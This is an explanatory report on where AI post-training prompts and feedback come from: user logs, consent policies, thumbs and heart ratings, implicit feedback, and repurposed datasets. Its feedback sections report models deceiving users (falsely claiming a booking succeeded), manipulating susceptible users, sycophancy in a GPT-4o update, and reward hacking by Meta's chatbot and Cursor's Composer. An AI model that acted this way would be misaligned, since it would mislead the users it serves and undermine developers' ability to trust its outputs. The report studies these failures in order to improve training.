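A log is also limited to what people think of asking. GPT-3's logs made instructions look like a minor need because the model was bad at following them. The same can happen with any weakness that users learn to work around. If a model writes poor Portuguese, its Portuguese-speaking users may switch to English or leave, and the next log will contain less Portuguese. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, partly because customers got access through a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees and leaned towards their networks.

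Some useful prompts are rare in user logs because few people have a reason to send them. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there were many theories about the apparent need to do so. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too few questions with false premises. They suggest collecting prompts designed to expose this weakness, and a contractor can write a hundred of them in a day.

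### Who has agreed to what

For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained on prompts that API customers had typed into the Playground, after notifying them. It now trains on API data only if the customer opts in, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). Companies usually train on consumer chatbot conversations unless the user opts out.

The table draws on OpenAI's rules, Google's notice and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, all as of the second half of 2026. The Meta row is based on an older report, Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024).

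| Company | Does it train on consumer chats? | How users can keep chats out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Opt out, or use a temporary chat |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's training setting allows it | Turn the setting off, or use an incognito chat |
| Google | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Turn the setting off, or use a temporary chat |
| Meta (November 2024) | Yes | Opt out in Brazil or Europe; elsewhere, delete the conversation |

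Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes Anthropic's August 2025 policy change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users switched this on, and would now do so unless they switched it off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice. Both descriptions are fair. Existing users had to make a selection in a pop-up window by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude, but anyone who accepted the new terms without disabling the setting became a source of training data.

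The change also affected how long Anthropic keeps chats, which is now five years if the user allows training and 30 days otherwise. Five years is long enough for one conversation to supply prompts for several generations of models. Users can withdraw permission later, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that their data stays in models already trained and in training runs already started.

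Opting out of training has exceptions, and the one for feedback is the easiest to overlook. If a Claude user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Google doesn't train on new chats when "Keep activity" is off, but if the user sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats. Anthropic may also use conversations it has flagged for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses.

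Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that Facebook's privacy policy of December 2025 covers people's prompts to Meta's AI, the responses and any feedback. Users who know that a question may affect the ads they see might decide not to ask it, which would keep it out of the logs.

Few of the logged queries used for training come from business customers. OpenAI excludes their data by default, Anthropic's consumer terms do not apply to its commercial services, and Google has separate rules for business, education and public sector customers. A developer may therefore have millions of logged requests for recipes and essays but few usable ones from banks or law firms, even if such firms are among its best customers.

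EU and UK data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, but consent is only one option. Another is "legitimate interests", under which a company can use the data without asking first, though users can object. Google relies on legitimate interests when it uses chats to improve its models, and on consent when it uses audio and recordings of live sessions.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that a company's legitimate interests can justify training an AI model on personal data. The company must show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The board also said that whether a trained model is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it.

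Language models can repeat text from their training data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating large amounts of text and searching it for memorized passages. Ouyang and colleagues cite this work in discussing the known risks of language models. But GPT-2 was trained to predict every word of its training text, whereas RLHF doesn't normally train a model to reproduce its prompts.

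The direct risk from a logged prompt should therefore be lower, but the answer can contain the same details. If a user gives a landlord's name and address and asks for a letter of complaint, a good letter will include both. A model trained to imitate that letter is trained to reproduce them word for word, so a developer that removes personal data has to check the answers as well as the prompts.

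## Can users' own feedback stand in for paid labels?

A labeler could only guess what the WildChat user who was buying a car from a junkyard wanted to find out. If users judged the answers to their own prompts, nobody would have to guess, and developers wouldn't have to pay for the judgements. Users give explicit feedback when they deliberately rate an answer, such as with a thumbs-down, and implicit feedback through their behaviour, such as rephrasing a request after a poor answer.

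### How often users react

Users rarely give explicit ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's own developers. The 372 people in the sample sent about 36,000 messages but clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 replies, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages.

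Users express approval or frustration more often in their next message than through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the sentiment of every message that followed an answer. It rated about 7% of all messages as negative and 1% as positive, and together these made up more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. On a sample that two researchers labelled by hand, the model's ratings matched theirs 75% of the time. At first the model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the team had it rate only the developer's own words.

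In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. It classified 26.51% as retries of an earlier request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail, and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were retries of this kind.

The 26.51% figure is not a complaint rate, because someone who asks for more detail may have liked the first answer. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used WildFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had labeled signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in 88,920 WildChat conversations. About 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction.

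Complaints outnumber praise in all these counts. This makes it harder to train on preference pairs, which need a good answer as well as a bad one. Users who complain identify the bad answer and often describe what a better one would contain, but somebody still has to write the better answer.

### Turning complaints into preference pairs

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, have a language model write the chosen answer in a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). Suppose a user asks how to insulate an attic, reads the answer and then asks for some figures. GPT-4o classifies the second message as a retry with feedback. Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model that the team is training, then rewrites the first answer to include figures. The rewrite becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. A reward model scores both, and the team discards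 the pair if the rewrite scores lower. Another filter removes low-quality examples, and the team trains the model on the rest with DPO.

Each pair also includes a persona, a short description of what the user tends to want, such as statistics and short paragraphs. A language model writes the persona from that user's past conversations.

The second variant of RLHI handles requests that drew no follow-up. Llama generates 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them based on the persona and the conversation. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. The user doesn't judge any of these answers and influences the choice only through the persona.

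To test both variants, Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations from each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's earlier conversations, then chose between the new model's answer and ChatGPT's original one. The team also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test in which GPT-4 Turbo judges pairs of answers to a fixed set of instructions, with a correction for answer length.

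| Training | Win rate on the WildChat test | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| RLHI: rewrites that use the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without a persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| RLHI: reward model with a persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Much of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. When Llama wrote new answers without seeing the feedback or its earlier attempt, training on them still raised the win rate on the WildChat test from 32.5% to 46.3%. Feedback added another 5.7 points on that test but only half a point on AlpacaEval. Personas also added more on WildChat (3.4 points) than on AlpacaEval (0.9). This makes sense if feedback mainly teaches a model what particular users want, since AlpacaEval's prompts aren't tied to particular users.

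A model judged both tests. In a smaller check, ten people each compared answers at 50 points in the conversations. They preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they too were judging for users they had never met.

Filtering made a much larger difference. The rewriting method gained 23.4 points on the WildChat test with filtering and 2.5 without it. On the standard tests, it gained 17.7 points with filtering and 3.3 without. Users supplied the complaints, but the method worked well only when a reward model trained on more conventional labels checked the results.

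Filtering may have been especially important in this set-up. WildChat users were reacting to ChatGPT's answers, but Jin and colleagues didn't want to train Llama on those, so they had Llama write replacements. Llama saw the surrounding conversation, which should have helped the replacements fit, but some users probably complained about faults that the replacements didn't have. A follow-up can also add a fact that the first message left out. If someone asks what to pack for Iceland and then mentions that they are going in January, the first answer may have been reasonable, and training on that pair would reward the model for guessing the month.

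RLHI also improved reasoning, but with simulated users. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems from a dataset in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed out where the mistake was without correcting it, and Llama tried again. Training on the results raised Llama's average score on four maths and science tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Since the annotators had already found the errors, this experiment shows what a model could learn from users who always identify mistakes correctly.

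DRIFT uses the answer that a real user disliked as the rejected answer. The model being trained writes the chosen answer from the whole conversation, including the user's complaint. After each round of DPO, the updated model writes new chosen answers for the next round. The method doesn't check that each chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

Wang and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The 7-billion-parameter version's score on WildBench, a test built from difficult WildChat requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, although more than half of that gain came from a warm-up on 491 conversations in which a satisfying answer followed a disappointing one.

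They also tried the reverse method, SPIN, which used answers that had satisfied users as the chosen ones and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. After two rounds, the WildBench score had fallen to 37.9, while DRIFT reached 51.1 with a similar amount of data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of satisfying answers became outdated as the model changed. Another possible reason is that those answers came from older versions of ChatGPT and Qwen2.5 could sometimes already do better, so users' past complaints may be more useful than their past praise for improving a newer model.

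Another method uses feedback without training the model. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal activity when it gives a first answer with its activity after the user asks for changes. They average the difference over many of one user's conversations, then add that average to the model's activity when it answers a new question from that user. A language model judge rated the best version about 241 Elo points above the unmodified Qwen3-8B, which corresponds to winning roughly 80% of comparisons. All 40 users in this test were simulated, so it is unclear how well the method works for people who change their minds.

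### Who reacts, and when

Users who rate answers aren't a random sample of all users. Suppose 90,000 people prefer plain answers and 10,000 prefer warm ones. If 0.1% of the first group and 5% of the second give one heart each, always to the kind they prefer, plain answers get 90 hearts and warm ones get 500. A model trained on those hearts would become warmer, although 90% of users prefer plain answers.

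Something like this may be happening on Meta AI. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often give one as they say goodbye. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that were trained on paid annotators' judgements. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, all with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

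| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to 1,280. The chatbot also became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

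It is hard to know how many people wanted a more cheerful chatbot. Jin and colleagues summarized the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 84.5% seemed to want a serious, professional tone and only 4.9% a casual or humorous one. WildChat and Meta AI attract different people, but a company that looked only at heart reactions would be unlikely to notice users who want a serious tone.

The simplest safeguard is to give hearts less weight. At a weight of 0.1, the chatbot gained about a third as many extra hearts as at the higher weight and lost a quarter as much helpfulness, and Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes. But the safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Filtering such examples out of the training data made only a marginal difference, so the team relied on the separate safety reward.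 They also suggest counting hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, which should stop most of the premature goodbyes, but they have not tested this.

Hearts were more useful for checking models than for training them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly to earn hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Before releasing a new version, Meta could therefore predict whether it would get more hearts.

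Another Meta team reached a similar conclusion about thumbs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that people often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it when the final answer arrives, so a reward model trained on these thumbs favours long answers over questions, even when a question would help. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the reward model can score well by recognizing the kind of conversation and ignoring how good the answer is.

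Version 12 won up to 70.7% of comparisons judged by reward models, but real users' engagement fell. Nie and colleagues then decided to use predicted thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation, only to help select examples for supervised training, not as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They also recommend keeping a new version's reward-model win rate below 65%, since a higher rate may mean that the model has learned to exploit the reward models.

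Of the eight versions that Meta released to the public, all but version 12 increased engagement in seven-day tests. The later versions did well under the new rules, but the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data, so the effect of the rules alone is unclear. Engagement is also a different goal from usefulness, since a character that is hard to stop talking to would score well even if it wasn't useful.

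Nie and colleagues had millions of users but still kept trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. They found that user signals were noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they could control what annotators judged and how.

Implicit feedback also has a self-selection problem. The rewriting method in RLHI learned from just 1,268 users, in a log with more than 200,000 IP addresses, because Jin and colleagues kept only people with enough conversations and meaningful feedback. Variety within that group helped, since a model trained on the same amount of data from only ten heavy users did consistently worse. Capping the number of examples per user is therefore a sensible precaution, but it can't add the views of people who leave without writing anything.

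### When users thank a model for failing

Users can only judge what they can see. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. Han and colleagues likewise found that their heart-based reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when such mistakes accumulate. A very small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, carried out 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes, and the updated model carried out the next day's tasks. The study followed 127 of these runs, most for two weeks and some for up to a year.

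When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's exam score rose from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after a week and 27 after two. In a year-long experiment, five models that judged themselves but also had access to the user's comments peaked at an average of 52 around the sixth day and ended the year at 5.

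A separate judge that read only the user's side of the exchange did better as long as users reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the simulated users more polite. One asked for men's loafers, got nothing, thanked the model warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction its top score, so the model trained on a failed attempt. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night, meaning the model mostly stopped buying anything. Each of the three had trained on one to three such polite failures.

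The next judge first decided whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and rated the reaction only if they had. On recorded reactions from the earlier runs, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. But it also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70% before. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 reached by models trained on true outcomes. The fifth scored 0 after learning from a single polite failure on its first night.

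By day 60, the scores of the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their training examples were correct. The strict judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the perfect judge, which had access to the outcome. This scarcity may explain the decline, although some models in an earlier experiment learned from even fewer examples and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes limiting the perfect judge to two examples a day as well, which would show whether scarcity is enough to cause the decline.

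Interpreting users' reactions more accurately doesn't help when users don't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database where the agent changed their bookings and orders, so they often thanked it sincerely after it had made a mistake. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on these reactions fell from 23% to 4%. With training on true outcomes, the rate still fell to 13%, so the feedback explains only part of the decline. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where models trained on customer reactions ended at 2% and those trained on true outcomes at 35%.

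The models were tiny, the users were simulated, and most of what the models learned in the shop was how to complete a purchase. A larger model with more varied training data would probably not collapse after one bad example. But the problem of the grateful customer doesn't depend on model size. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's judgment only where the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist.

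### Learning to please

The errors described so far come from users who react rarely, politely or without enough information. Reinforcement learning adds another problem because it rewards a model for finding whatever earns a good reaction.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly. In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

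In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. Within a few rounds, a model that had started with ordinary safety training was encouraging them. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users reward this encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice.

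The simulated users were designed to give bad feedback, so the experiments can't show how common this would be with real people. They do show that a small minority can be enough. They also suggest one advantage of paid labels. A model usually knows nothing about the labeler who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt its flattery to that person. (Workers who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did, are an exception.)

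Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first, mixing established safety data into the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, even when safety data made up 75% of the examples. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the model is safer than it is. The second, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, worked better but not reliably. In the booking scenario, the trained model stopped lying but began to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

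Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the manipulative model scored about the same as the original. An average over all users can easily hide what happens to a few.

Five months later, a milder version of the problem reached the public. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

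OpenAI misread several warnings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's usual evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That user test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. It offered little independent evidence, because a model trained partly on such ratings was likely to do well on it. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

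The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when user tests look good. Its account includes no measurements of how well these safeguards work or how much the thumbs ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This aim is sensible, but long-term satisfaction is harder to train on. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day with Meta AI were somewhat more likely to still be using it in the second week. They also warn that long-term signals like retention are much harder to predict from a single response. Someone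 may stop using a chatbot because of one bad answer, or because the exam they were studying for is over.

### Judging by what users do

Some products can observe what users do with an answer as well as what they say about it. Cursor, a code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model behind this feature handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that the company trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject. Programmers don't have to stop and rate anything, because accepting a suggestion is part of their work.

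Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks, on how people respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects reactions to the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the model and releases it if it passes tests. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits remained in people's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

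These gains are modest, but whether a programmer keeps an edit is better evidence of its quality than a thank-you. Programmers can run the code, and they have no reason to keep broken code out of politeness. The evidence is still imperfect because people also keep code with bugs they haven't found.

Composer learned to exploit this reward too. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer started making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

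Users' thumbs ratings of Meta's characters discouraged clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many. Neither signal is a good measure of how often users wanted to be asked. Cursor noticed its problem because it was tracking the share of responses that contained edits, which was not part of the reward.

Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect slower responses as coding models take on longer jobs and people check on them only every few hours. There will be fewer reactions to learn from, but more of them will be to finished work that the user can test.

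## What happens when prompts are taken from existing datasets?

A developer with little money for contractors and no product that collects user queries can download existing prompts. Most of these repurposed prompts come from academic task collections, web forums, exams and competitions, or earlier datasets for training assistants.

A repurposed prompt usually comes with a judgement, such as a label, a vote count, a correct answer or a preference. The developer can keep that judgement or take only the prompt and have a person or a model judge new answers.

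### Turning a benchmark item into an instruction

Long before ChatGPT, researchers built labelled datasets for narrow language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, each combine many of these datasets and add a plain-language instruction to every task.

Converting dataset items into prompts is mostly mechanical. Ouyang and colleagues give an example from Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a dataset that tests whether a claim follows from a passage. They used the converted items to test models, but the same method produces training prompts.

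| Part of the original item | What it becomes |
|---|---|
| A passage saying that maglev trains seem technically ready for commercial use | The same passage, under the heading "Passage" |
| The claim that maglev is commercially used | "From this passage can one reasonably conclude that Maglev is commercially used?" |
| A label: the claim does not follow | The target answer "No" |

A program can apply this template to every item in the dataset, so one question yields hundreds of prompts with the same instruction (277 in OpenAI's version of RTE).

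Converting a dataset example into a prompt loses the reason for asking the question. Someone who reads about maglev trains and wonders whether any are running probably wants to know where. "No" is correct but not very helpful, and a better reply would explain that the passage only describes the technology as ready. In SFT, the model learns to imitate the bare "No". In the reward model stage, a labeler who sees two answers that both consist of "No" has no basis for ranking them.

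Small choices in the template can change the task. The Winograd Schema Challenge dataset, for example, gives a sentence such as "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry" and asks whether it is true or false that "she" refers to Joan. OpenAI's template asks whom "she" refers to, which is closer to a question a person might ask. A program then converts the model's answer back to true or false for scoring. Both versions have a known correct answer that a program can check, which is the main advantage of academic data.

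### Why did labelers prefer InstructGPT to FLAN and T0?

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well these collections could replace OpenAI's own data. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. From each run, they kept the version whose answers their reward model scored highest, which in both cases had trained on 896,000 examples. Labelers comparing the models' answers to customers' prompts preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

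Those two figures exaggerate the difference between the prompts. InstructGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, while the FLAN and T0 models had only supervised training. The test prompts favoured InstructGPT too, because they came from customers using earlier InstructGPT models on the same website, although none of these customers' prompts were in its training data.

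A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's SFT baseline, which was GPT-3 fine-tuned only on answers written by labelers. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against it, and the T0 model won 26.8%. The baseline had about 12,700 different prompts, roughly a seventieth as many as the other two models. Even though it went through them 16 times, it trained on fewer than a quarter as many examples in total.

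Contractors wrote 89% of the baseline's prompts, so sharing a source with the test can't fully explain this result. The answers also differed. Labelers wrote the baseline's answers in the style OpenAI specified, while many FLAN and T0 answers are short labels like the "No" about maglev trains. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers, OpenAI could have paid labelers to write new answers to FLAN's prompts and trained a model on those.

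Ouyang and colleagues blame the prompts, arguing that academic datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, whereas customers more often wanted open-ended writing. They also doubt that such datasets can be varied enough in the ways that matter to users. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes this data more mildly as "not fully representative" of how people use deployed models.

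Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts also lowered GPT-3's score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. Without solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 before this training and 43.7 after. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text brought the score back up to 59.9. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the most capable instruction-following model would train on both customers' prompts and existing datasets, and most open recipes now do.

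### Forum questions and votes

Forum posts are closer to real requests than benchmark items are, because the person asking usually wants an answer. Some of the first RLHF experiments on language models used Reddit posts as prompts, and the task was to summarize them. Many Reddit users end a long post with their own summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). According to *COPR* (2023), the preference data combined these summaries with others written by several models. Paid annotators, rather than Reddit users, then chose between two summaries of the same post.

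When a dataset comes from a site where users vote on answers, the votes can replace annotators' judgments. Reddit users can vote comments up or down, and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. If one answer has 200 votes and another has 100, a program can record the first as chosen and the second as rejected. ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, is a popular source of questions for these datasets. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 examples from 18 areas of Reddit, including anthropology and legal advice, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). People wrote all the answers in SHP, whereas a model generated those in HH-RLHF.

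Timing is the most obvious bias in votes. Suppose 10,000 people see an answer posted in the first ten minutes, and 2% vote for it. Another answer arrives that evening, when only 1,000 people see it, and 10% vote for it. The early answer ends up with 200 votes and the late one with 100, although readers were five times as likely to vote for the late one. To correct for this, SHP includes only pairs in which the more popular comment was posted later. This removes the head start, but it also discards pairs in which the better answer was posted first and got more votes.

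Other biases are harder to filter out. Readers can often see a comment's score before they vote, so an early lead can attract more votes. A joke may outscore a careful explanation. Norms also differ between forums, and an answer that regulars like for its bluntness could seem rude coming from a chatbot. On Stack Exchange, the person who asked the question can mark an answer as accepted, but votes come mostly from people who didn't ask the question and may never try the advice.

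*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of human and AI judgements, reports that models trained on SHP showed no meaningful improvement over supervised fine-tuning once the researchers corrected for answer length. The result was the same when a language model supplied the preferences, so the votes may not be the only reason. The forum's questions or its human-written answers may also have been poorly suited to this kind of training.

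### Exam problems and earlier datasets

Exam and competition problems lose less than most academic tasks when they are turned into prompts, because they already require a student to give a correct answer to a fixed question. *Rufus-Air* uses about 58,000 maths problems, 43,000 science questions and 20,000 logic puzzles in its first reinforcement learning stage. A program scores the answers, so this stage involves no human feedback. Most of the problems include an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box, and the typical reference answer is five tokens long.

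Checking only the final answer lets a model earn full reward for a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Problems that ask for a proof or an essay don't fit this format, so they tend to be left out.

Earlier instruction and preference datasets need the least conversion because they already look like conversations with an assistant. The developer mainly has to decide whether to keep the old answers. UltraFeedback, for example, is a widely used set of prompts with answers from several models and scores from GPT-4. A developer can train on those scores directly, or keep the prompts and replace everything else, as *Rufus-Air* did with HH-RLHF after comparing three public preference datasets.

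### How open recipes combine them

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, set the pattern for later open recipes. It combined prompts from many public datasets with new ones that a language model wrote to fill gaps in skills such as maths and precise instruction following. The institute then reused the recipe for its OLMo 2 models, leaving out sources without permissive licences. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the OLMo 2 prompt set had about 939,000 prompts for SFT and between 367,000 and 378,000 for DPO, depending on model size.

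The institute's next recipe, *Olmo 3* (2025), has about 260,000 preference pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), nearly half of them were made without a judge. A large model wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer was better. For another 125,000 pairs, a GPT model judged the answers. The last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

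The Swiss project *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) took all its preference prompts from Olmo 3's set. Removing very long prompts and those that overlapped with test sets reduced the number from 259,922 to 245,898.

| Source of the prompts | How the prompts began | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 "persona" sets (five) | A model wrote tasks for imaginary people | 12.9% |
| Dolci Precise IF | Requests with added rules that a program can check | 12.3% |
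| WildChat | Logged queries to ChatGPT | 11.5% |
| WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot | Safety tests, mostly model-written | 10.7% |
| OpenThoughts3 Science | Science questions from a public reasoning dataset | 10.4% |
| Dolci Python Algorithms | Programming exercises compiled for Olmo 3 | 9.6% |
| UltraFeedback | An earlier preference dataset | 8.6% |
| FLAN | Academic tasks | 6.0% |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | Coding tasks that a model made harder | 5.1% |
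| SciRIFF and TableGPT | Tasks about scientific papers and tables | 3.9% |
| Aya and OpenAssistant | Prompts by volunteers | 2.6% |
| Four others | Mostly model-written problems and conversations | 6.2% |

WildChat, Aya and OpenAssistant, the clearest cases of people writing requests for an assistant, make up only 14% of the mix. Language models wrote at least twice as many prompts. The categories also overlap, because UltraFeedback includes some prompts taken from FLAN and from chat logs.

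Four years after OpenAI's test, Apertus still uses nearly 15,000 FLAN prompts, but without their original answers. Xu and colleagues discarded those and had 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, answer every prompt. Qwen3-235B then scored the answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. For pairs built from this pool, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. With new answers, even a yes-or-no question about maglev trains can produce a useful comparison between a bare "No" and an explanation.

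Replacing the answers and labels brings in the new judge's preferences. The judge, Qwen3-235B, was also one of the 24 models, and it supplied the chosen answer in 21.6% of pairs. A newer Qwen model had a slightly higher average score but supplied the chosen answer in only 16.2%. This may be because the judge favours its own writing, which Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out.

Keeping old preference pairs can pass on problems that aren't visible in the prompts. The study of sycophancy found that Olmo 3's tendency to agree with users more than doubled during DPO. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the pairs made from a large and a small model's responses.

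### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on a test's questions can get a high score without being good at the subject. This contamination is a particular risk with repurposed prompts, since many come from the same exams, websites and academic collections as the tests. A few memorized answers can greatly raise the score on a short test. AIME, a US mathematics competition that developers often use to compare models, has 30 problems a year, so each memorized answer can add 3.3 percentage points.

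Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for phrases from the tests. *Rufus-Air* took about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and removed any training example that contained at least half of them. For maths and general science, it checked every eight-word phrase. It then used a model to find training problems with a similar meaning, and the team compared these by hand.

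Matching every phrase found 26 contaminated pairs of training and test problems, and searching by meaning found another 42. Most were AIME problems from 2024, some copied exactly and others slightly reformatted. The phrase search found only one from 2026. Older tests have had more time to spread through public datasets, so a developer should probably trust a model's score on last year's competition less than its score on this year's.

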